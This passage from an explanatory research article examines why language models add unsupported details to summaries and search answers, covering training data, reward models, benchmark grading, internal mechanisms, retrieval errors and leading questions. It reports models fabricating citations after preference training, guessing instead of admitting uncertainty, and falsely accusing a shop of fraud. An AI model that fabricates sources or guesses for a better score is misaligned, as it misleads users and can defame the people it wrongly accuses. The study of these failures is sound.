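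Filtering out unsupported summaries can remove most of the training data. *CaPE* (2021) reports a filter that kept only 24.6% of XSum, and warns that the discarded examples may also help models learn the task. For XLSum, *mFACE* (2022) used a model to judge whether each article implied its summary. The share that passed ranged from 28% for Punjabi to 69% for Japanese, and was below half in all but three of the 45 languages. Some of these failures may be the judging model's mistakes. For Scottish Gaelic, filtering reduced 1,313 training examples to 557, which leaves little to learn from.

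Another approach keeps the dataset but reduces the influence of suspicious examples. The training loss penalises low probabilities heavily, so a few invalid references can change a model's behaviour a great deal. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) describes a method that trains the model normally for a while and then skips the examples with the highest loss. The resulting summaries matched the human references on factual accuracy.

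Loss truncation assumes that models find unsupported references hard to predict. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) supports this for individual words. It found that models learned unsupported words in the references later than supported ones and predicted them with less confidence. But *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found only a marginal difference in loss between clean and noisy references when comparing whole examples, and many summaries still contained unsupported names after truncation. Both findings can be true because a single hard-to-predict word, such as an unsupported year, adds little to the loss of a sentence that is otherwise easy to predict.

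Flawed reference summaries can be corrected instead of discarded. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts spent about 70 hours each marking unsupported content in 100 patient summaries by doctors and 100 by language models. Researchers then removed or replaced the marked passages in the doctors' summaries. Large language models fine-tuned on the corrected summaries hallucinated less and kept the key information. Like the BBC journalists, the doctors had included facts that were missing from the source text and that the models could not look up.

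Together these experiments make it very likely that training on unsupported references causes models to make unsupported claims. They are weaker evidence about current assistants, which learn to summarise from a broad mixture of instructions and examples that developers rarely publish. References can also teach models to add less, which may be one reason BART made so few circumstantial inferences about dialogues.

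### What ratings reward

After fine-tuning, developers usually collect judgments, from people or other models, about which of two answers is better. They may train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. A rater who doesn't check a summary line by line against the source will see an unsupported detail as extra information, so ratings could favour fuller summaries even if nobody wants invented details.

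Most of the evidence that raters have such preferences comes from tasks other than summarisation. According to the review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a model trained on their judgments can get a higher reward for inventing a plausible answer than for admitting ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research in which raters preferred answers that agreed with them. That preference might affect a search like the one in the Munich case, where the question already contained the word "scam".

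Invented citations provide a more direct test. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models, including versions of the same model saved at different stages of training. Some of the questions had no correct citation. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in models with only pretraining to 56.7% after the later stages. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the later versions but not in the pretrained ones. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone did not explain the increase.

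Naboulsi also trained a preference model on surface features of citations, without telling it whether the cited works existed. It rated the output of the later versions higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. An evaluator who counted sources without opening them would also favour the later versions. Readers expect citations in a scholarly answer, much as they expect advice in a consumer warning, and in this experiment the later stages of training made models far more likely to cite works that don't exist.

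The experiment does not establish that ratings were responsible. The later stages included fine-tuning on examples as well as training on preferences, and a model that has learned to follow instructions will tend to produce citations when asked. Naboulsi also predicted that the increase would be greatest on the questions that most encouraged fabrication, but it was not. A review, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), likewise treats the idea that rewards favour answering as a hypothesis. It proposes training models under randomly assigned rewards and measuring fabrication, useful coverage and unnecessary refusals on the same questions.

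Training on ratings also removes some errors. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which it reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can often recognise a well-known falsehood, but to notice an invented detail they would have to look up a citation or reread the source. The effect on summaries may therefore depend on how carefully raters check, but neither the citation experiment nor the two reviews of raters' preferences measured this for summaries.

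Safety training could also contribute, because it teaches models to be cautious about subjects such as medicine and fraud. A model might carry this habit into a summary and add a warning that the source doesn't contain. The Munich overview can't settle whether this happens, because a model following the usual form of a consumer warning would have added the same advice. To test it, researchers could have the same model summarise the same articles before and after safety training, and count the warnings that no article contained. They would need to count advice and accusations separately, because adding "keep your receipts" is harmless in most summaries, while adding "this is a known scam" accuses someone of fraud.

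### Grading that favours guessing

Kalai and colleagues also argue that errors from pretraining survive later training because common benchmarks reward guessing. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points for answering and 0 for leaving it blank, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Developers use such scores to compare models and to choose data and methods, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess.

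The remedy they propose is to penalise mistakes and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and "I don't know" earns 0, a model with probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering. This is positive only when $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs three points, and answering pays only for a model that is more than 75% sure.

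In 2026 the team published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which included an experiment on 4,326 factual questions. Four leading models of the time answered each question twice, and a simple procedure withheld a model's answer if its two attempts disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also lowered the share of correct answers, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the procedure, even though it improved all four models' scores when each mistake lost one point.

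The experiment shows that a common way of grading makes a useful correction look bad, but nobody retrained a model under different grading rules, so we can't conclude that this grading caused the models to guess. Santosh Vempala, one of the authors, called the earlier work "entirely theoretical" in a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Naboulsi similarly criticises the analysis for attributing guessing to both a lack of knowledge and an incentive to answer without separating the two empirically.

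Wei Xing, an assistant professor who wrote about the paper for a general audience, doubts that better grading would be enough. Xing argues that users want confident answers, and that a system that works out how certain it is needs more computation than one that guesses. Companies that sell to consumers would therefore have commercial reasons to keep models guessing even if the benchmarks changed.

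Others have argued that hallucination is unavoidable in any language model. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's non-technical summary of the 2025 paper, rejects this because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. A mathematical bound on pretrained models therefore does not imply that a finished assistant will invent things at the same rate.

The argument about grading applies almost unchanged to answers based on search results. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search fails to find a clear answer. If someone asks whether a shop is fraudulent and none of the pages addresses this, a model that answers "yes" has some chance of earning the point, but it has none if it replies that the pages don't contain the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests this separately by asking for a value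 that is missing from a document given to the model. To respond correctly, the model has to notice that the value is missing, however much it knows about the subject.

An ordinary summary is different because it has no blank to fill. Nobody asked how Greg and Betsy were related to Johnny, so the model could have just written "Johnny". Leaving out a doubtful detail lowers the score only if the grader penalises omissions, as a grader who compares the summary with a fuller reference does. Checking whether details are true would not remove the incentive to add them, because a correct addition such as "2016" would pass.

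Maynez and colleagues' data contain a small example of this trade-off. They used an automatic judge to choose, from four models' summaries of each article, the one that the article most clearly supported. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for the best single model to 31.5%, while the score for words shared with the reference fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Some of that fall occurred because the other three models had much lower scores to begin with.

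## How a category's typical facts get attached to a particular subject

When choosing each word of a summary, a model can draw on both the source and its stored knowledge, such as which language people speak in Japan or what a subscription trap involves. For models with public parameters, researchers can measure how much the source and the stored knowledge each contribute to a given word. Their experiments also show that a model can pick up a subject from one part of its input, recall a typical fact about it, and attach that fact to a different subject.

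### Reading and recalling

The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two changes to them.

*Attention* moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. When the model predicts the next word, attention gives each earlier token a weight and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the vector at the current position. Each layer has many attention *heads* working in parallel. Some heads mainly copy earlier tokens, which makes a name in an article more likely to appear in its summary.

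*Feed-forward networks* work on one position at a time and have no access to the rest of the text. They add information that the model learned to associate with patterns in the vector. The vector for "Honda", for example, can pick up the information that Honda is a Japanese company.

If $x_{l-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $f_l$ are the additions from attention and from the feed-forward network, the layer's output is

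$$x_l = x_{l-1} + a_l + f_l$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Each component only adds to the vector, so researchers can isolate its contribution and remove or amplify it to see whether the output changes. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, describe attention as what the model reads and the feed-forward networks as what it recalls.

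These roles overlap because attention can move stored knowledge. Once a feed-forward network has added "Japanese" at the word "Honda", attention can carry that information into a sentence about something else, even though the text never mentions Japan.

### What differs when the output is unsupported

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) measured both contributions in Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model. The study used RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people marked the unsupported content. RAGTruth includes news summaries, answers to questions and texts written from structured data. The study assumed that the text supplied to the model was accurate and relevant.

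For each token the model wrote, the team computed two scores:

$$E = \cos(\bar{s}, x) \qquad\qquad P = \mathrm{JSD}(q_{\text{before}} \,\|\, q_{\text{after}})$$

Each attention head has an *external context score* $E$. To calculate it, the team took the 10% of source tokens that the head weighted most heavily, averaged their final vectors to get $\bar{s}$, and measured how closely the direction of $\bar{s}$ matched that of the new token's vector, $x$. Each feed-forward network has a *parametric knowledge score* $P$, which measures how much the network's addition to the new token's vector changes the word probabilities that the vector implies. $P$ is zero when the probabilities stay the same.

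In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the external context score was lower on average for responses with hallucinations than for truthful ones. The feed-forward networks in the later layers changed the word probabilities more when the response contained hallucinations. The heads with the clearest differences also tended to be copying heads. These heads had often attended to the right passage, but the model lost the information afterwards.

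The figure of 1,006 heads is weaker evidence than it looks. An unsupported word is likely to differ in meaning from the source because its content isn't there, and this lowers $E$ whatever the head did. The team's interventions avoid this problem. While the model processed truthful responses, the team added noise to the copying heads and amplified the suspected feed-forward networks. Both changes disturbed the model's predictions much more than the same treatment of other components. These results show that supported text depends on these components, but ordinary hallucinations could still have other causes.

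Dassen and colleagues later examined citations in long reports that two Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. Correct citations came with larger feed-forward additions than incorrect ones, perhaps because recalled knowledge can confirm what the model has just read. A simple classifier using ReDeEP's scores, rebuilt for the larger model, separated correct citations from incorrect ones little better than chance. More recall therefore does not always mean more invention. These findings are compatible with ReDeEP's, since predicting a citation number is different from predicting a fact and the two teams measured the feed-forward contribution differently.

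Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, make a similar point by dividing each token's probability among seven sources, including the question, the supplied text and the words already written. A large contribution from the feed-forward layers is normal for "the" or "of" but suspicious for a name. Some warning signs reversed between models. A large contribution from a final rescaling step to numerals indicated hallucination in Llama-2-7B but accuracy in Llama-2-13B.

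In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that models produce unsupported output when the source contributes only weakly. They took real hallucinations from RAGTruth and had three models continue from the words just before the unsupported fact. With the evidence intact, the models chose the supported fact about 62% of the time. When the researchers removed everything that attention carried over from the evidence, the rate fell to between 8% and 14%.

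They also tried the reverse, adding the evidence's contribution again at four times its strength in cases where a model's next token was still wrong. The share of continuations with the supported fact rose from 28.8% to 57.5%, compared with 25% after a random change of the same size. So in many of these cases, the right information had reached the model's internal state but was too weak to determine the next token.

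This remedy works only if the source supports an alternative. Nobody in the chat about Johnny mentions whose child he is, so giving the chat more weight would presumably strengthen its misleading hints too.

Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, tested whether the spread of attention over the source reveals hallucinations. In machine translation, this worked well for detecting output unrelated to the original sentence. On two sets of news summaries, it was right only 57.2% and 57.6% of the time, with both kinds of error weighted equally; guessing would score 50%. Their explanation is that a model can attend to the correct words in an article and still misstate them. They did not test this separately, and their summary experiments used T5, an older model. However, the explanation agrees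 with Sun and colleagues' finding that information often disappears after attention has picked it up.

### A car maker and the language of a film

A model can also attend to words that have nothing to do with its subject. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3 to complete a sentence about the original language of the film *A Secret*, and it answered "French". When they added an unrelated sentence before it, stating that Honda produces the Honda Civic, the answer changed to "Japanese".

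The prompt contained neither "Japan" nor "Japanese", so the model could not have copied the answer. Cheng and colleagues call their explanation *class-based generalisation*, which has two steps:

1. The unfinished sentence about the film calls for a language, so the model forms the class "languages".
2. The model fills this class with a feature of something in the prompt. Honda has several features, such as its country and its year of foundation, and the country is the one that leads to a language.

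The same Honda sentence leads to "Japan" when the question calls for a place. The model therefore takes a feature from the unrelated sentence and turns it into the kind of answer the question calls for. The following examples are from the same study, and the last two come from larger models, Pythia 12B and Llama-3 70B.

| Unrelated sentence | Sentence to complete | Answer alone | Answer with the unrelated sentence |
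|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota produces the Toyota Alphard | The original language of *A Hunting Accident* | English | Japanese |
| Amilcare Ponchielli plays opera | The original language of *A Hunting Accident* | English | Italian |
| The Indo-Greek Kingdom follows Buddhism | The continent of Alpha Island | Alpha | Asia |
| Cologne Cathedral takes its name from Peter | What Montana borders | Wyoming | Germany |
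| David Hatch works for the BBC | Where Rudolf Lothar died | New | London |

Each answer is a single token, so "New" is probably the beginning of a longer name such as New York.

The full experiment covered 39 types of factual relation, such as a person's employer or a film's language. The researchers combined about 27,600 questions with 3,900 unrelated sentences each, which gave 106 million prompts. Adding an unrelated sentence changed 38.3% of Llama-3's answers and 48.0% of those from Mistral, another small model. Llama-3's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, because many of its answers were already wrong and changing one wrong answer to another doesn't affect the score. Sometimes the unrelated sentence also led to a correct answer by accident.

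The 38.3% includes changes from any cause. To isolate answers that came from the added sentence, Cheng and colleagues defined a *context-based candidate* as an answer that ranked in the model's top three with the sentence but outside its top ten without it. Llama-3's top answer was a context-based candidate in about a quarter of its prompts.

They then annotated 500 of these candidates by hand. Of these, 81.6% used an identifiable feature of the added sentence, 84.4% belonged to the class the question called for, and 71.0% met both conditions. Some of the 500 ranked second or third, so the 71.0% is not a share of the models' final answers. This type of explanation also doesn't cover the other 29.0% of the candidates.

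As a further check, the team paired 100 sentences with 100 questions from each class and measured how closely each sentence $C$ went with its candidate answer $A$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(C, A) = \log \frac{P(C, A)}{P(C)\,P(A)}$$

This quantity is zero if the sentence and the answer occur together no more often than by chance. The average was about 4. The team had selected the candidates because they appeared with the added sentences, so some association was inevitable, but the result confirms that particular sentences kept producing particular answers across many questions.

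Larger models were no less susceptible. The top answer was a context-based candidate in about 24% of prompts for Llama-3 70B, 25% for Llama-3 8B and 32% for Pythia 12B. Rewording the questions also made little difference.

Other research suggests that irrelevant text can change a model's answer even when it offers no obvious alternative. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* and is then asked the same question after a passage about medieval poetry. It cites experiments on six models in which irrelevant text displaced the answer learned in training in over 60% of such cases. Cheng and colleagues describe what tends to replace that answer.

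### How the two answers compete

To test whether the model forms a class before an answer, Cheng and colleagues converted the vector at the final position into word probabilities after each layer. For one prompt, the most likely word midway through Llama-3's 32 layers was "languages". It then became "English", and changed to "Japanese" only in the last feed-forward network. Across prompts, words for the class gained probability early, and specific answers followed in the middle layers. The answer from the question and the answer from the unrelated sentence both became more likely, and layers 17 to 24 largely determined which one prevailed.

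A word's rise in probability doesn't prove that it affects the final answer, so the researchers also added noise to the words for Honda or for the film, which disrupted the answer. They then restored the original vectors one position and one layer at a time. When restoring a vector brought an answer back, it showed that information for that answer travels through that position and layer. Information about the film reached the final position from about layer 8, and information about Honda from about layer 17. Both routes were active whichever answer the model gave, and their relative strength determined the result.

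In the last experiment, the researchers took 1,000 prompts on which the model had favoured an answer based on the unrelated sentence in the context, and blocked attention to that sentence in layers 17 and 24 only. In 465 cases, the model switched to an answer based on the question. The average probability of the context-based answer fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, whereas blocking two random layers lowered it by only 4.5 percentage points. The opposite intervention, on prompts where the model had favoured the answer based on the question, switched 225 of 1,000 answers. Blocking two layers left more than half of the context-based answers in place, so other layers must also carry the information.

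The habit behind these errors can also be useful. Knowing that Honda is Japanese helps a model answer questions about the company's home country, even ones that weren't in its training data. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) tested this connection by teaching five models artificial facts. The models extended real associations, such as living in Paris and speaking French, to new cases. They did the same, though less strongly, with associations that had no causal basis. The paper suggests that one learning mechanism may produce both. If so, training that suppressed the false associations might weaken some valid ones.

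### When the common case displaces the particular one

In the Honda example, an unrelated sentence supplies the wrong feature, but a model can make a similar mistake without one by ignoring a word that makes its subject unusual. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) names this effect *knowledge overshadowing* and reports that models trained only on true statements still merged them into false ones when one condition in a question dominated another.

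A longer study by the same group, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer". The formula for this error is

$$P(Y_b \mid X_{\text{share}} \odot x_b) \;\longrightarrow\; P(Y_a \mid X_{\text{share}})$$

Here $X_{\text{share}}$ stands for the words shared by a common type of statement and a rarer one, and $x_b$ for the word that identifies the rarer type. The symbol $\odot$ means that $x_b$ appears somewhere within the shared words. The correct answer is $Y_b$, but the model behaves as if $x_b$ were missing and produces $Y_a$, the answer that usually goes with the shared words.

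To find out when this happens, the researchers trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens. They measured the rate $R$ at which the common answer displaced the rarer one, relative to how reliably the model gave the common answer where it was correct. If the common type of statement appears $P$ times as often in training as the rarer type, then

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\!\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

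where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount to the error rate. The same relationship held for the length of the whole phrase relative to the distinguishing word, and for the size of the model. When the researchers used these curves to predict errors in existing models that they had fine-tuned on invented facts, the predictions were off by 8% on average.

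The finding on size, like Cheng and colleagues' result for the 70B model, gives a reason to doubt that size alone will solve the problem. It does not show that the largest current models make the most errors of this kind, because the experiment changed model size while holding the training data constant, and developers usually train larger models on more data.

Most of this research concerns facts that a model recalls from training, but one example is closer to summarisation. The researchers asked GPT-4o about putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, and it correctly gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. They then described the box at greater length, with "a dead cat" as one item in a list, and the answer became 50%. Both prompts said the cat was dead, but in the longer version GPT-4o followed the well-known thought experiment, which begins with a living cat, and overlooked the single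 word "dead". This is one example and not a measured rate, but a long article can contain many such words.

### Typical facts in summaries

Research on summaries has found similar errors, but mostly in older models and without tracing the errors through the models' layers. *AdvSumm* (2025) studied how often summarisers state a nationality that they associate with a person's name. BART did this more often for Asian countries than a version of BART trained to resist such associations. In another example from the paper, a summary of a news story added "the wounding of three others", which the article did not mention. Reports about violence typically include injuries, so a reader would have little reason to doubt this detail.

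Names can trigger additions. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) gave summarisers news articles with altered names. The models sometimes restored the original name, or supplied a first name where the article had only a surname. BART and Pegasus, another older summariser, often introduced a writer as part of a "series of letters from African-American journalists", a stock opening they attached to whichever name was in the article. This is close to class-based generalisation, since the model recognises a type of article and adds what usually goes with it.

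Newer models also add a lot of material when the task allows it. In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) gave six models up to 50 sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked them to write about its topic using this information. With enough sentences, the share of supported statements in most models' English answers levelled off at 70% to 75%. For OpenAI's o3 and Qwen 3 235B, which reason at length before they answer, it was about 55%. Unsupported material became more common towards the end of the answers, like the closing comments that annotators found in Llama's summaries of conversations.

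The instruction did not forbid additions, so these percentages probably overstate what a request for a summary would produce. The study also classified statements only by whether the text supported them, so an unsupported statement could be a new inference rather than a recalled fact. Stored knowledge does seem to have mattered, though, because the supported share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers fell from 76% to 65% when the researchers replaced names in the text to make it false.

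The phrase "their son Johnny" has the same two parts as the Honda example, since "their" determines what kind of word must follow and hints in the chat supply the word. But these hints are about Greg, Betsy and Johnny, whereas Honda has no connection with the film. Nobody has tested whether the model's internal steps are the same in both cases.

### How far this explains the scam warning

These experiments apply to the Munich overviews only by analogy. Cheng and colleagues tested *base models*, which have had only pretraining, on prompts of two short lines with single-token answers. Google's system had further training and wrote several paragraphs using pages that a search engine had selected. Instructions could help such a model ignore irrelevant material. But a search system presents its pages as relevant, which gives the model more reason to use them than to use a random sentence about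 Honda.

The telephone invoices are the closest match. A search for a scam calls for details of how a shop cheats its customers, and the law firm's article described how another company did so. If the model received this article, it could copy the invoices and the "Premium Gold" packages without needing to recall anything. Cheng and colleagues mention this special case of their effect, in which the prompt already contains a word of the right class and the model is more likely to copy it directly.

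ReDeEP's account fits this claim poorly. A model that copied details from the invoices would have been drawing heavily on its input, so its external context score could have been high. The error would be attributing those details to the wrong company, which the score does not measure. Sun and colleagues excluded this problem by assuming that the supplied text was relevant.

Research on how models track such links is therefore more informative here. In one experiment in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a model read which object was in which box and was then asked questions such as where the medicine was. Blocking attention from the final position to the object's name in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. The paper found that the model uses several signals to match objects to boxes, including the items' position in the text. A system that reads about several publishers similarly has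 to match each accusation to the right publisher. Similar names, such as Verlagshaus24 and Medienverlag24, could make this harder.

The model's knowledge of the subject may matter too. *PRISM* (2026) reports that strong stored knowledge can override correct evidence in the input, while misleading text tends to dominate when the model knows little. This finding rests partly on attention maps, which do not establish what caused an answer. But it would fit the Munich case, since a model has probably learned much less about a specialist publisher's online shop than about a famous company, and so has little knowledge with which to correct details taken from an article about someone else.

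Overshadowing fits the accusation of subscription traps better. The customers who complained had wanted their magazines and not received them. That detail distinguishes a badly run shop from a fraudulent one, much as "dead" distinguishes the cat in the prompt from the one in the thought experiment. Complaints about subscriptions, combined with a search for a scam, are far more typical of pages about subscription traps than of pages about badly run shops. A model that gave too little weight to the undelivered magazines would have produced the usual accusation, even if it had processed every review.

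## How merged pages and leading questions shape search summaries

In the experiments with Honda and Schrödinger's cat, researchers chose the text that the model received. In search, the system chooses the text, and its choice depends on how the user words the question. A search summary can therefore go wrong before the model starts writing, for instance if the system picks pages about a different company.

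### From the question to the citations

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software finds pages for a question and gives parts of them to a language model, which writes an answer with links. Systems differ in their details, but at any stage they can attach a claim about one subject to a different subject.

According to *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026), a study of question rewriting, commercial systems routinely have a model rephrase the question before searching, or have it write an imaginary page that answers the question and then search for real pages that resemble that page. If someone searches for a shop's name and the word "scam", the imaginary page would probably be a consumer warning. The system would then look for consumer warnings, and the best match might be about another shop.

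The system then ranks the available pages. Some methods count the words that a page shares with the question. Others convert the question $q$ and each page $d$ into vectors, $\mathbf{v}_q$ and $\mathbf{v}_d$, and compare their directions:

$$\text{score}(q, d) = \frac{\mathbf{v}_q \cdot \mathbf{v}_d}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_q \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v}_d \rVert}$$

The score approaches 1 as the page's content gets closer to the question's. The company's name and words like "subscription" and "scam" all affect the vectors, so an article about subscription traps at Medienverlag24 could rank above a page about delivery times at Verlagshaus24. *Masking or Mitigating?* also cites research in which rankers of this kind consistently gave higher scores to short pages that repeat names and share words with the question, even when other pages contained the evidence.

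Because pages can be long, systems often cut them into passages. In one experiment in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025), passages were 512 words long, with half of each repeated in the next, and the model received the ten highest-ranked ones. A passage from the middle of an article may refer only to "the company" because the name appeared in the opening paragraph. The model then has to infer which company is meant, and the name in the user's question is an obvious candidate.

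The model writes one continuous answer from all these passages. It has to merge them to some extent because users want a single account. But combining two passages about "the publisher" is valid only if both refer to the same publisher.

Finally, the system attaches links, either while the model writes or afterwards. A link usually follows a whole sentence, which may contain several claims. The law firm's article in the Munich case, for example, supported the details of the invoices but not the claim about who sent them. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found answers from AI search engines read fluently but often contained unsupported statements or inaccurate citations.

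### Different subjects with the same name

In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested whether models can distinguish people, places and organisations that share a name. They collected Wikipedia passages about these namesakes and used a language model to write questions that each passage answers differently. One question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama-2-7B merged them into one man who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. GPT-3.5 gave Felix's dates without a first name, and GPT-4 gave both men's names and dates.

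Lee and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 1 on whether they gave each fact together with the right full name. The five models scored between 0.70 and 0.80 when they received one passage at a time, but none scored above 0.5 when they received the passages about all the namesakes together. Some of this drop came from omissions, because a model that described only one Grundy also lost points. Still, the models were much more reliable at extracting a fact from a single passage than at matching several facts to the right namesakes.

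At least 84% of the words in the answers came from the passages, so a check for overlapping words would miss many merged answers, in which every date is real and only the person is wrong.

These models date from 2023 and earlier. Including two examples of complete answers in the prompt raised GPT-4's share of complete answers by 20 percentage points, to 58%. But newer systems can still confuse people who share a surname. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared three ways of answering 20 questions about filings with the US securities regulator. Some questions concerned people who shared a surname with someone else in the data. The 180 attempts produced six confident falsehoods, and in all six the system had confused people with the same surname.

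All six came from a system in which the model wrote database queries. The system that retrieved passages by similarity made no such error, but it passed only 3 of 15 attempts at questions that a single document could answer. The test was small, and its questions were designed to make identifying people by surname risky. It shows that a database query matching only the surname can cause the confusion, even without long, messy web pages.

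Other recent work describes the same problem without measuring how common it is. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example of a model combining facts about two defendants as if they were related. Practitioners interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) found it hard to tell whether two entries in their data referred to the same thing or just had similar names.

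Verlagshaus24 and Medienverlag24 are similar but not identical names, so the model had more evidence for telling them apart than it had with the two Senator Grundys. But a good summariser also has to recognise that different names can refer to the same company. A shop may appear under its brand in one review, under its parent company in another and under a web address in a third. A system that never connected different names would miss many real links, but if it connects them too readily, it will treat separate companies as one.

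### Summaries of several documents

*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) is an early detailed study of summaries based on several documents. It used two benchmarks, one of news articles and one of conversations. Earlier researchers had generated all the documents from lists of points, so Belem and colleagues knew which points a correct summary could contain. They gave sets of two to ten documents to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B, and asked for a bullet-point summary of one subtopic. Another model then compared each bullet point with the list for that subtopic.

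Between 20% and 45% of the bullet points in the news summaries had no match, depending on the model and the number of documents. For conversations, the range was 52% to 75%. The paper calls all of these bullet points hallucinated, but one could lack a match even though a document supported it, for example because the point belonged to another subtopic.

Two of the researchers read more than 700 bullet points from summaries of two documents to identify errors. In the news summaries, the most common errors were points that were irrelevant or too general. Models reworded the subtopic, added opening remarks or takeaways, or included points unrelated to it. Between 9% and 37% of the errors misrepresented a detail, for instance by presenting one person's opinion as a general claim. Between 0% and 9% were fabrications, meaning points that the documents contradicted or didn't support.

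The rate of unsupported claims in the news summaries was therefore far below the rate of mismatches. The 75% figure comes from the conversations, where the mix of errors may have been different, but it is still a poor estimate of how much the models invented.

Errors became more common towards the end of the summaries, whatever the number of documents. The first few bullet points were an exception, because models often began with a broad introductory statement. GPT-4o and Gemini also tended to finish with one or two takeaways, much like the closing comments Ramnath and colleagues found in Llama's summaries. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may follow the usual structure of a text or imitate the documents. Another possible reason is that the prompt didn't specify how many points to write, so a model that had used up the relevant material could continue with more general statements.

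In the experiment most relevant to search, researchers asked models to summarise what a set of documents said about a subtopic that fit the documents' theme but that none of them discussed. They told the models to reply "No insights found" when this happened. GPT-3.5 wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of cases, and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 did best, but still wrote one in about 29% of the news cases. The models generally became more likely to do this as the number of documents increased.

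A search engine can easily create the same situation because it returns the closest pages it has, even if none of them answers the question. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors* describes a case in which someone asked how much a company called Green Fields had raised in December 2018, and the system retrieved text about 2018 that didn't mention fundraising. The model took the missing information to mean that the company had raised nothing, and said so. The Munich overviews instead affirmed an accusation that the linked pages didn't establish.

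### Questions that assume an answer

The wording of a question can make a "yes" more likely. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions at five levels of presupposition. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile. The neutral version asked the model to verify this. In the second, the user mentioned having heard it and asked for more information. The third called it widely accepted and asked for further evidence. The last two asked for an article and a report confirming it.

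The table gives the percentage of false claims that two models correctly disputed when they reasoned before answering. The models had no documents to consult.

| Form of the question | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| Mild presupposition | 71.1% | 79.2% |
| Clear presupposition | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Request for an article | 61.4% | 70.3% |
| Demand for a report | 63.3% | 58.8% |

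Stronger presuppositions generally increased accuracy on true claims. Gemini agreed with 80.3% of true claims in response to neutral questions and 91.4% in response to demands for a report. Stronger wording therefore made the model more likely to agree whether or not the claim was true.

The last two rows partly measure how readily models follow instructions, because a model may write a one-sided report on request even if it would not otherwise support the claim. The fall between the neutral and mild versions is smaller but more relevant to ordinary searches. Sathyanathan and colleagues also examined 240 answers in which two open models had supported false claims. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always after a request for an article or report. In 43%, the models had left out contrary evidence, selected only supporting evidence or misrepresented facts.

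*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) kept the facts constant and changed only the question. In one task, models sorted posts from a personal finance forum into categories such as "fraud and scams", and the question could name the correct category or a wrong one. Across the multiple-choice tasks in law, finance and medicine, Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.4% of questions correctly when the question named the right option and 34.3% when it named a wrong one. For the 70B version, the figures were 67.3% and 61.0%. Larger models were generally less easily misled.

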